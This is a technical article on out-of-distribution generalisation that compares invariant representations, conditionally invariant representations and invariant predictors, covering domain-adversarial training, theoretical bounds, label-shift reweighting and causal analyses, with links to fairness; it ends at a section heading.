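# Invariant mechanisms versus invariant representations in out-of-distribution generalisation and fairness

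## What can be held constant when the data change

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data from conditions that differ from those of its training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The guarantees of low error in statistical learning theory hold only if new examples follow the same distribution as the training examples, and this condition fails when a hospital uses a diagnostic model bought from another country. Most research on the problem looks for something that stays constant as conditions change and bases the model on it. Researchers have disagreed over what that should be. Some look for features of the input that have the same distribution everywhere. Others, in a line of work that grew from the mid-2010s, look for features whose relation to the target is the same everywhere, often on the assumption that a stable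 causal mechanism underlies that relation. The same choice arises in work on algorithmic fairness, where the condition that changes is a person's demographic group.

### Cows on a beach

The standard example comes from image recognition. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial tagging service on photographs of cows. For cows in an Alpine pasture, it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow". One picture got only labels such as "water" and "beach", and the closest label for another was "mammal".

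Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose that most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand. Suppose also that the pictures come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between green and cow is strong in both countries, but the small difference suggests that it may break elsewhere. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data discards this evidence.

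In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) concedes that a network with unlimited data would use the animal's shape rather than the grass. Shape goes with the label every time and green only nine times in ten, so minimising the error in either country would lead the network to use shape. The network can learn to use the grass when data are limited and it has more parameters than examples.

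Beery and colleagues also measured the effect in less unusual pictures. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken at the same ten sites on other days and at nine new sites. On photographs that contained an animal, the error rose from 19.06% at the old sites to 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not account for the rise. Cropping each photograph to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. Even with most of the scenery removed, the error more than doubled at the new sites, so scenery cannot have been the only cause of the increase.

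Larger models still make such errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about photographs in which the context or a nearby object points to a wrong answer, such as a person who walks with ski poles but is not skiing. The best of the 15 vision-language models they tested scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% for random guessing. That figure exaggerates the general problem, because Yang and colleagues drew the questions from the mistakes of one of these models, GPT-4o, and the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists the habitual pairing of objects with backgrounds as an important reason why such models report objects that are not in the picture.

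### Environments, risks and shifts

An *environment* (or domain), written E, is a condition under which data were collected, such as a country, hospital, camera site, year or demographic group. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of the input X and the target Y. A *nuisance variable* is a property of the input that the prediction should not depend on, such as background colour.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand. The suspected causes included room lighting, worn cameras and irregular use of pupil-widening drops. None of these causes the disease. According to Wang and Veitch, they mislead ordinary training only if they are correlated with the disease in the data, for instance because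 staff more often leave the lights on for patients who see badly. A *spurious feature* is one whose correlation with the target changes between environments, as would happen with brightness if only some clinics had this habit.

A predictor f has two parts. The *representation* Φ computes features from the input, and the *classifier* w turns these features into a prediction, so that f(X) = w(Φ(X)). Researchers use the word classifier even when the target is a number. In a deep network, Φ might be every layer except the last. The *risk* Rᵉ(f) is the average loss of f in environment e, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the true target. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over the pooled data. Researchers who study out-of-distribution generalisation usually aim instead for a low *worst-case risk*, the maximum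 of Rᵉ(f) over every environment that the model might meet, including those that supplied no training data.

Whether to judge predictors by their worst case is debatable. Arjovsky notes that some environments are harder than others and will dominate the worst case, so two predictors can tie on the hardest environment even though one of them does needlessly badly on an easy one. The alternative is to average over environments, weighted by how likely each is, but hardly anyone can specify those probabilities.

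Both goals require an assumption about what the environments have in common. Two classical assumptions are *covariate shift* and *label shift*. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the probability of each target given the input, P(Y|X), stays fixed. For example, a clinic may start seeing older patients, but a patient of a given age and condition runs the same risk as before. Under label shift, the class frequencies change while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as when an epidemic triples the number of sick people without changing the symptoms of the disease.

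Whether the relation between input and label stays constant depends on what counts as the input. Given the whole picture of a cow, the label is certain in both of Arjovsky's countries, and only the mix of pictures changes. The relation itself changes if the input is only the background colour, so an otherwise harmless change in the mix of pictures becomes harmful to a network that relies on background colour.

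### Mechanisms and interventions

Causal models help explain why some relations change and others do not. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random term. This equation, or the conditional distribution it yields, is the variable's *mechanism*. An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) says that an intervention on a variable "overrides the normal equation" for it, "while leaving the other equations unchanged".

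*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about skin cancer, simplified here to three variables. Sun exposure raises the chance of the cancer, the cancer changes the colour of a mole, and the task is to predict the cancer from exposure and mole colour. If the model is used in a sunnier country, the mechanism for exposure changes and more people fall ill, but the risk at a given exposure stays the same. If it is used instead in a population with a different range of skin tones, the mechanism for mole colour changes, so the same disease looks different. Rules that predict the cancer from mole colour, alone or combined with exposure, then go wrong, even though the mechanism that produces the cancer has not changed.

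A fixed mechanism for Y is therefore a different assumption from a fixed P(Y|X), since X may include effects of Y. Krueger and colleagues (2020) call these the "fixed mechanism" and "fixed relationship" assumptions, respectively, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Under a fixed mechanism, the causes of Y are a safe basis for prediction, but not necessarily the best one. Kostin and colleagues add another symptom that looks the same in both populations, though the modeller does not know this. Exposure and this symptom together also have a stable relation to the disease, and may predict it better than exposure alone.

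### Three statements of independence

Data do not show mechanisms directly. They show distributions, and the candidates for what to hold constant come down to three statements about these:

- **Φ(X) is independent of E.** The features have the same distribution in every environment. They form an *invariant representation*, which is what adversarial feature matching tries to learn.
- **Φ(X) is independent of E given Y.** Within each class, the features have the same distribution in every environment. They form a *conditionally invariant representation*.
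- **Y is independent of E given Φ(X).** The same features go with the same probabilities of the target in every environment. Such features are *equipredictive*, and a predictor built on them is an *invariant predictor*. Invariant causal prediction searches for input variables with this property.

Two fairness criteria result when E is a demographic group and a model's score replaces Φ(X). Demographic parity means that the score is independent of the group, and sufficiency means that the outcome is independent of the group given the score.

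Made-up counts show that one of the statements can hold when another fails. Two countries supply 200 photographs each. Country A's show 100 cows and 100 camels, and country B's show 140 cows and 60 camels. The table sorts the same photographs separately by background, by the result of an imperfect horn detector, and by the animal's outline.

| Feature | Value | A: photographs | A: cows among them | B: photographs | B: cows among them |
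|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | green | 100 | 90 (90%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Background | beige | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Horns detected | yes | 100 | 90 (90%) | 132 | 126 (95%) |
| Horns detected | no | 100 | 10 (10%) | 68 | 14 (21%) |
| Outline | cow-like | 100 | 90 (90%) | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| Outline | camel-like | 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |

Half the photographs are green in both countries, so the background is a perfect invariant representation. But it is not equipredictive, because a beige photograph shows a cow 10% of the time in country A and 60% of the time in country B. The rule "green means cow" classifies 180 of 200 photographs correctly in A and 120 in B.

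The outline shows the opposite pattern. Cow-like outlines appear in 50% of the photographs in A and 75% in B, so a training penalty on unequal feature distributions would push a model away from using them. But in both countries, nine in ten photographs with a cow-like outline show a cow, and classifying by outline gets 180 photographs right in each.

The horn detector fires on 90% of cows and 10% of camels in both countries, which makes it conditionally invariant. It has neither of the other two properties, because cows are more common in B. The rule "horns mean cow" still gets 180 right in B, but its probabilities are no longer accurate, because the chance that a detection is a cow is now 95% instead of 90%.

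Some of this follows from arithmetic. The share of cows in a country is the sum, over the values of a feature, of how common each value is times the share of cows among photographs with that value:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | Φ = φ) · P(Φ = φ)

If both factors are the same in every environment, P(Y) must be the same too. So when class frequencies differ between environments, no features can be both an invariant representation and equipredictive, and a researcher has to choose between the two properties. When the frequencies are equal, a conditionally invariant representation has all three properties, and the choice matters less. A constant feature, which ignores the input, has the same distribution in every environment but predicts nothing, so every method must also require the features to predict Y.

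In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that resembles the background rows. Its input has one bit that always equals the label and another that disagrees with the label at a rate that varies by environment. The second bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in every environment, so even a reversal of its relation to the label can't be detected from its distribution. They also trained an image network, using an objective that rewards well-separated classes, on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the training waterbirds have water behind them. The network correctly classified 10.9% of the test waterbirds on land backgrounds. This result comes from one objective and one small network trained from scratch, but it shows that features can separate the training classes neatly without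 having a stable relation to the label.

Which of the three statements can reasonably be imposed depends on how the data were generated. Wang and Veitch work out which one holds for the part of the input that the nuisance variables do not affect. In the retinal photographs, the disease causes the image, and the distribution of that part within each class stays constant. When that part consists of the causes of the target, the distribution of the target given that part stays constant instead. In their product review example, a reader's verdict of "helpful" and the cheerfulness of the text share a hidden cause that differs between books and electronics, and the overall distribution of the unaffected part stays constant.

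### One word for several properties

The literature uses "invariant" for all of this. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) calls features "domain-invariant" when they are independent of the environment. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, call a feature invariant when the target is independent of the environment given the feature. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) calls this second property "conditional invariance", which a reader could easily take to mean that the representation is conditionally invariant. An "invariant representation" in a title may therefore refer to either the background or the outline in the table above.

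Krueger and colleagues drew a distinction that several later works follow. They call a representation Φ equipredictive if P(Y|Φ) is equal in all environments, and reserve "invariant representation" for equal P(Φ) or equal P(Φ|Y). Koyama and Yamaguchi had called the equipredictive kind a "(maximal) invariant predictor", but Krueger and colleagues changed the name because Φ is a representation and not yet a predictor. They also argue that, "Unlike invariant predictors, invariant representations can easily fail to generalize OOD". Their reason, which the arithmetic above illustrates, is that equal feature distributions force a model to predict each class at the same rate in every environment, which is a mistake when class frequencies differ between environments.

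The positive half of the case relies on a theorem by Koyama and Yamaguchi, which states that the most informative equipredictive features achieve the lowest worst-case risk. The theorem holds only if the set of environments is varied enough. If every animal the model will have to classify is in its natural habitat, the background remains useful and a predictor that ignores it is not the best one. If the set includes photographs taken in total darkness, even the animal's appearance has no fixed relation to the label.

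*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the term "equipredictive", and contrasts it with a requirement on the prediction itself, that a model should give a particular cluster of cells the same label regardless of which hospital produced the image.

### Mechanisms in the world and modules in a model

A mechanism is part of the world, or of a causal model of it. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes are distributed differently in the two countries, but the temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same because the same physics produces it. A *module* is a part of a trained model that its designers mean to correspond to one such mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues hope that a model made of modules would have to adapt only a few of them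 in a new environment and could reuse the rest. They also call the parts of the world's causal process "modules", which makes it easy to assume that a network has learned separable mechanisms because the world has them.

A relation may hold in every training environment and still break when someone intervenes on the feature, so a stable statistic is not the same as a mechanism. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) states that "observational invariance is not interventional invariance". With learned features, it may even be unclear what such an intervention would be. Moving a weather station uphill changes its altitude in both Austria and Switzerland, but the seventeenth coordinate of a network's representation may stand for different things in different environments.

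## Making features look the same in every environment

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model often has many images of its own but few expert labels for them. Adapting a model to such a place is called *unsupervised domain adaptation*. The source environment supplies inputs with labels, and the target environment supplies only inputs. Researchers can check whether Φ(X) is independent of E, because that depends only on the inputs. They can't check whether the features have the same distribution within each class, or the same relation to the label, because both involve the target's labels. An invariant representation was therefore a natural goal. Fairness researchers pursued the same goal to hide a person's sex or race from a classifier.

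### A network trained against a discriminator

The best-known method comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network, known as DANN, has three parts. The encoder Φ turns each input into features. The label classifier w predicts the class from these features, and a *domain discriminator* predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its own loss, L_domain. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder and the label classifier to lower

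L_label(source) − α · L_domain(source and target)

The minus sign means the encoder's loss falls when the discriminator does badly. The weight α sets how much the discriminator's failure counts relative to accuracy on the source. If training succeeds, even a good discriminator does no better than chance, because the features have nearly the same distribution in both environments.

In the image experiments, each training step used a batch of 128 images, half from each environment. The label loss came from the source half only, and the domain loss from the whole batch. Standard software changes every weight to lower a loss, but the encoder has to raise the discriminator's loss. Ganin and colleagues solved this by putting a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the discriminator. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so one ordinary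 training pass improves the discriminator and makes the features harder to tell apart. They raised α gradually from 0 to 1 because the discriminator's early predictions are mostly noise.

The table gives their accuracies on the target for four pairs of image sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and MNIST-M shows the same digits over patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and GTSRB contains real traffic signs.

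| Source → target | Source labels only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method closed between 43% and 80% of the accuracy gap between training with no target labels and training with all of them. It failed to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. Ganin and colleagues suggest this is because a network trained on MNIST keeps the two datasets far apart in its features, while one trained on the varied SVHN pictures already mixes them. The gains were also small on Amazon reviews, where the task was to learn from reviews of one kind of product and predict whether reviews of another kind were favourable. DANN beat the same network without a discriminator on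 nine of twelve product pairs, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

### Kernel distances and matching within classes

A discriminator is one way to measure how far apart two sets of features are. Another is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs no second network. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar pairs of points and a low value to dissimilar ones. If s and s′ are features of random source inputs, and t and t′ are features of random target inputs, then

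MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

The maximum mean discrepancy between two environments is large when feature vectors are more similar to others from their own environment than to those from the other environment. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the features have the same distribution in both environments. Researchers add it to the training loss as a penalty, so the encoder learns to reduce it.

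Either measure can also compare environments within each class. The penalty then compares source cows with target cows and source camels with target camels, and the aim becomes a conditionally invariant representation. This is simple when several environments have labels. In unsupervised adaptation, the target has no labels, so the method uses the model's own predictions instead. *Conditional domain adversarial networks* (CDAN) multiply the features by the predicted class probabilities before passing them to the discriminator, which can then compare inputs that the model assigns to the same class. If those predictions are wrong, the method aligns the wrong groups.

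### The bound behind the method

The theoretical case for matching comes from a result that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed from 2006 onwards. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, it says that for every classifier f in a chosen class,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d(S, T) + λ*

R_S and R_T are the error rates on the source and the target. The distance d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

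To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that reaches λ*. On the target, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_T(f) is at most R_T(f*) plus their rate of disagreement there. This rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most d. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_S(f) + R_S(f*) of the time. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

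Estimating d requires no target labels, which is why Ganin and colleagues could build it into training. They approximate it as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier that separates source from target features. The result is 2 if the environments are perfectly separable and 0 if the classifier is guessing. Their measurements on the Amazon reviews show that a higher value does not always mean worse adaptation. An earlier method, which learned features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, helped adaptation even though it made the product categories easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the bound, because better features can lower the other two terms.

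The term λ* is where the argument for matching becomes weak. The bound holds for a fixed class of classifiers on a fixed input, but an encoder changes what the classifier receives. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, restate it for a learned representation:

R_T(w∘Φ) ≤ R_S(w∘Φ) + d(Φ) + λ*(Φ)

Fixing Φ limits the classifiers to those that can be computed from Φ(X). This smaller set contains fewer pairs that might disagree, so the distance cannot increase. It also contains fewer candidates for the best joint classifier, so λ* cannot decrease. Training reduces the first two terms but may raise the third undetected, because λ*(Φ) depends on the target's labels. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that users of the bound often treat this term as a constant.

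Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the problem can't be detected from the data. Inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is positive in the upper half. The source covers only the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target covers the other two. Suppose Φ keeps only one coordinate. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both environments, and each predicts the source labels perfectly, since every source point on the left is in the upper half. A classifier trained on the vertical coordinate also labels every target point correctly, but one trained on the horizontal coordinate gets them all wrong. Both choices have zero source error and zero distance, so the training objective doesn't favour the vertical coordinate.

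In the earlier photograph example, the source would have cows on grass and camels on sand, and the target would have cows on sand and camels on grass. If the classes are equally common, background and shape each have the same distribution in the source and the target. Any given full picture has the same label in both, so the failure can occur even under covariate shift.

### An alignment that reverses the labels

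An encoder can also create a conflict between environments where none existed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with inputs on a line:

- Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 above −1/2.
- Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 below 3/2.

Before any encoding, one rule classifies everything correctly: predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2. Now let the encoder add 1 to negative inputs and subtract 1 from positive ones. Both environments become uniform on (0, 1), so no discriminator can tell them apart. But a source point now has label 1 if it lies above 1/2, and a target point has label 1 if it lies below 1/2. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given value is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so

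R_S + R_T = 1

for every classifier on these features. A classifier with no errors on the source is wrong about every target input. The encoder has reduced the distance to 0 and raised λ* from 0 to 1.

In this example, the features could have been matched without harm. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and replaces each target input x with 2 − x also makes both environments uniform on (0, 1), and it places inputs with label 1 above 1/2 in both. The two encoders have the same source error and alignment, but this one has a target error of 0% and the other has 100%. Telling them apart requires target labels or an assumption about which transformations are plausible.

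Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that makes the missing condition explicit by replacing λ* with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. When applied to learned features, the bound is small only if those rules are close after the encoding, which matching the features does not ensure.

### Class frequencies that differ

The classes are equally common in both environments in that example. When their frequencies differ, there is no harmless way to match the features. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the two errors together:

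R_S + R_T ≥ ½ · [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

It applies when the labels differ between environments at least as much as the features do. d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Its square is the average divergence, in bits, of each distribution from the midpoint between the two.

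The proof follows the route from the source's true labels to the target's true labels. It goes from the true labels to the predictions within the source, from there to the predictions in the target, and then to the target's true labels. The distance between true labels and predictions in one environment is at most the square root of the error there. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most that between the features, since computing a prediction from features can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. So

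d_JS(labels) ≤ √R_S + d_JS(features) + √R_T

and the bound follows, because the square of √R_S + √R_T is at most 2(R_S + R_T). If an encoder makes the features identical and the label frequencies differ, the errors can't both be zero. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the result to any number of classes and to CDAN, so passing the predictions to the discriminator doesn't remove the problem.

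Arjovsky and colleagues use a numerical case in the appendix to their paper on invariant risk minimisation, a method that instead seeks features on which one classifier is optimal everywhere. Two environments differ only in that half the source examples are positive and nine in ten target examples are. The images within each class look the same in both, so a good classifier trained on the source alone would also work on the target. Suppose instead that training has matched the features perfectly. The classifier then predicts "positive" for the same share q of examples in both environments. Its error in each is at least the gap between q and the true share of positives:

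R_S + R_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

If the classifier makes no errors on the source, then q = 0.5. On the target, it labels 50% of the examples positive when 90% are, so its accuracy is at most 60%. Accuracy falls to 40% in the worst case, where the positive predictions include all of the 10% that are truly negative. The appendix gives an upper limit of 20%, which doesn't follow from these numbers. The objection still holds with the correct limit of 60%, because always answering "positive" would be right 90% of the time.

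The general lower bound is much weaker here. The midpoint between shares of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7, and with H for entropy in bits, the squared distance between the label distributions is

H(0.7) − ½ · [H(0.5) + H(0.9)] ≈ 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147

Half of this is about 0.07, while direct counting gives 0.4. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. It gives 0 for their example on the line, where the class frequencies agree but the errors still add up to 1.

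### When only the mix of inputs changes

Matching features within each class avoids the problem with class frequencies. If the features of positives have the same distribution in both environments, and so do those of negatives, a classifier that uses them has the same error rate on each class in both environments. Its overall error rate can then grow by a factor of at most 1.8 when the share of positives rises from 50% to 90%, and it stays at zero if it was zero before.

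But this requirement can rule out good features when the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of label to input stays the same. For example, the outlines in the earlier table of photographs are equipredictive, but cow-like outlines are more common in country B. As a result, 90% of the cows in A have one, compared with 96% in B (135 of 140), and the share of camels with a camel-like outline drops from 90% in A to 75% in B. A penalty on differences within classes would push the encoder away from using outlines, even though one rule based on them works equally well in both countries.

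Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, the input takes finitely many values, the label is a fixed function of the input with some labels flipped at random, and only the input frequencies differ between environments. The unaltered input is then equipredictive. By Bayes' rule, though, the frequency of a feature value among positives depends on how common that value is overall:

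P(Φ = φ | Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Φ = φ) · P(Φ = φ) / P(Y = 1)

They show that for almost every pair of input distributions, no useful representation makes these frequencies agree. The argument depends on the flipped labels, because without them the encoder could output the true class itself, which has the same distribution within each class in every environment. Class-conditional matching is therefore safest for tasks such as recognising clearly photographed digits, where the input almost determines the label. It suits risk prediction less well, because patients with the same measurements may have different outcomes.

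Matching is unnecessary for some changes in the mix of inputs. If the source contains every kind of input found in the target, and the relation of label to input is stable, one can weight each source example by how much more common its kind is in the target. With enough data, this gives the right answer. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem of this sort with one in which much of the target lies outside the range of the source. The MMD between source and target was smaller for the second problem, even though only the first has a guaranteed solution. They propose penalising only the parts of the target that the source does not cover. In practice, the weights can be very unstable when some kinds of input are rare in the source, and high-dimensional data such as images seldom overlap enough for weighting to work.

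### Accuracy on digits during training

Zhao and colleagues tested for the predicted harm on real images by training DANN on four adaptation tasks. The tasks used MNIST, SVHN and USPS (another set of handwritten digits), which have different digit frequencies. In all four tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They conclude that training the encoder and discriminator for too long can hurt target accuracy when label frequencies differ.

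The curves fit the theory but don't establish the cause. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar, slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it grew much larger when they switched off the discriminator. Overfitting to the source seems to have caused that decline, and matching reduced it. A better test would deliberately change the class frequencies, or correct for them and see whether the decline disappears.

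### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues did both. They assume *generalised label shift*, which means that some representation has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target, although the class frequencies may differ. Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw input, which is unrealistic if, say, the source images are drawings and the target images are photographs.

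The method first estimates w_y, the ratio of class y's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. It uses the labelled source data to measure how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Under the assumption, these confusion rates also hold in the target, so the method can combine them with the frequencies of the classifier's predictions on unlabelled target inputs to estimate the true class frequencies there.

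Suppose, in the case of 50% and 90% positives, that the classifier is right about 80% of each class. It then labels 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of target inputs as positive. Working backwards requires two equations, one for each predicted class:

0.4 · w₁ + 0.1 · w₀ = 0.74

0.1 · w₁ + 0.4 · w₀ = 0.26

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, which turns the source's 50% positives into 90%. The discriminator then compares the target with the reweighted source sample, so matching the features no longer forces the classifier to predict the wrong number of positives. With real samples, solving the equations can be unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the non-negative weights that fit best and update them after every pass through the data.

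On the two standard tasks between MNIST and USPS, reweighting raised DANN's average accuracy from 93.15% to 94.90%. Keeping only 30% of the source images from half of the classes made the class frequencies differ more between source and target, and the gain grew to 9.3 points. Across 100 artificial tasks with different class mixes, the reweighted version did better than plain DANN every time, and by more when the class frequencies differed more. On the unbalanced digits, plain DANN's accuracy again fell after a few training passes, while the reweighted version kept improving. This is stronger evidence than the original curves gave that mismatched class frequencies cause the decline.

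A further comparison isolates the effect of the correction. Applying the true weights only to the discriminator's loss raised accuracy on the unbalanced digits from 83.24% to 94.41%. Applying different weights only to the classifier's loss, so that rare classes count as much as common ones, gave 84.52%. The absolute figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because they are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, and a hospital without target labels would not know when to stop.

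Reweighting doesn't repair an alignment that reverses the labels. In the example on the line, a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts each class for half of the target inputs. The estimated weights are therefore 1, the features match, and every target prediction is still wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted features is enough if the features form separate clusters, with each class in the same cluster in both environments. The reversing encoder violates this condition, and unlabelled target data can't reveal the violation.

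### Choosing the independence that fits the causes

Another reply accepts that each kind of matching sometimes fails, and asks when each is appropriate. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what users want of a single prediction. Suppose that a model predicts the star rating of a film from the text of a review. Replacing the name of a comedy actor with that of a romance actor shouldn't change the prediction. If X(z) is the review as it would have been with nuisance variable Z set to z, a predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* when

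f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

No dataset contains both versions of every review, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive independences that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy and that ordinary data can test. These depend on the direction of causation and on the reason why Z and Y are correlated:

- The label causes the text, as when an opinion of a film shapes the review. The prediction must be independent of Z given Y, which calls for matching within classes.
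- The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, as in the earlier example of product reviews and helpful votes. The prediction must then be independent of Z outright, which calls for matching the overall distributions.
- The text causes the label, but Z and Y are correlated only because of how someone selected the sample. The prediction must be independent of Z given Y, provided that Z tells nothing more about the label once this selection effect is removed.

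The two requirements usually conflict, so the researcher can't choose a penalty from the dataset alone and has to know how the labels arose. Even the correct independence is only a necessary condition, because it concerns distributions. A model could satisfy it and still change its predictions for individual reviews in ways that cancel out across the whole set.

Wang and Veitch extend this to cases where the nuisance variables are unknown and the data record only the environment. They assume that all causal relations stay fixed across environments, which differ only in a hidden common cause of the nuisance variables and the label. They prove that these assumptions allow only three families of causal structure, one for each of the three independence statements.

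Veitch and colleagues' analysis gives limited support to matching overall distributions, the condition that suits the helpful votes. Even in that case, removing every trace of the nuisance variables doesn't guarantee good predictions in other environments, because the hidden common cause can change how the remaining features relate to the label. They obtain a guarantee only by adding assumptions, including that the effects of the hidden cause and the text are additive and that the label frequencies don't change.

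With the retinal photographs, where the label causes the input, the error of a model matched within classes can change in a new clinic only because class frequencies differ there. Wang and Veitch observe that the label also causes the input in many image benchmarks, and they use this to explain why class-conditional methods have tended to beat overall matching on them. If they are right, those results don't show that class-conditional matching is better in general.

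They also warn that the wrong condition may increase a model's dependence on nuisance variables. This could happen with the retinal photographs if one clinic has more sick patients, because signs of disease would then be more common in its images. An encoder that has to make the two clinics' features look the same must offset this difference, and it can use room lighting or camera wear to identify which clinic an image came from. The penalty could then encourage the use of the variables it was supposed to remove.

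If engineers know the nuisance variable and can alter it, they can take a more direct approach, such as brightening or darkening each photograph and training the encoder to produce the same features for every version. Wang and Veitch prove that this works under all three structures if the alterations cover every value of the nuisance variables and change nothing else. Real alterations rarely meet both conditions. Changing the colours in a picture of a bird, for example, may turn it into a picture of another species.

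### A causal reading of distribution matching

Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, defend overall matching by giving it a causal meaning. They call a representation invariant if the environment has no total causal effect on it, meaning that intervening on the environment leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. In their assumed causal graph, the label and the environment each influence hidden factors such as shape and lighting, which produce the input. Because nothing in the graph causes the environment, observing an environment is equivalent to setting it by intervention. Features whose distributions match across environments are therefore invariant in this causal sense.

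The argument derives a causal property from an assumed graph, not one recovered from data. The graph also makes the label independent of the environment, so class frequencies are the same everywhere and the case of 50% and 90% positives can't arise. In *domain generalisation*, no data from the test environment is available during training. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that, without additional assumptions, there is no theoretical reason why features that match across the training environments should work better in a new one.

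Comparing every pair of environments takes a lot of computation when there are many environments, since ten already make 45 pairs. Chevalley and colleagues avoid this by drawing a batch from each environment, cutting it at a random point, and putting one piece into each of two mixtures. The penalty is the distance between the features of the two mixtures. Because each environment's share of the mixtures varies from step to step, features that match across all such mixtures also match across the environments.

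Chevalley and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the label Y and the environment D are independent coin flips, coded 0 or 1. The three observed factors are Y plus noise, 2Y + 2D plus noise, and D plus noise. With the strongest penalty, a classifier could no longer predict the environment from the features better than chance, but accuracy on the label was only 54.2%. They attribute the low accuracy to a strong correlation between Y and D, but the two are independent in their equations. A representation that kept only the first factor would be perfectly invariant and would allow about 69% accuracy, so most of the loss of accuracy came from the way the method enforced invariance.

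Another difficulty lies in the definition of causal invariance, so better training would not remove it. The encoder that reverses the labels on the line gives features that are uniform on (0, 1) in both environments. Changing the environment does not affect their distribution, so they count as causally invariant, even though the same feature value corresponds to opposite labels in the source and the target.

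## Finding the variables whose effect stays the same

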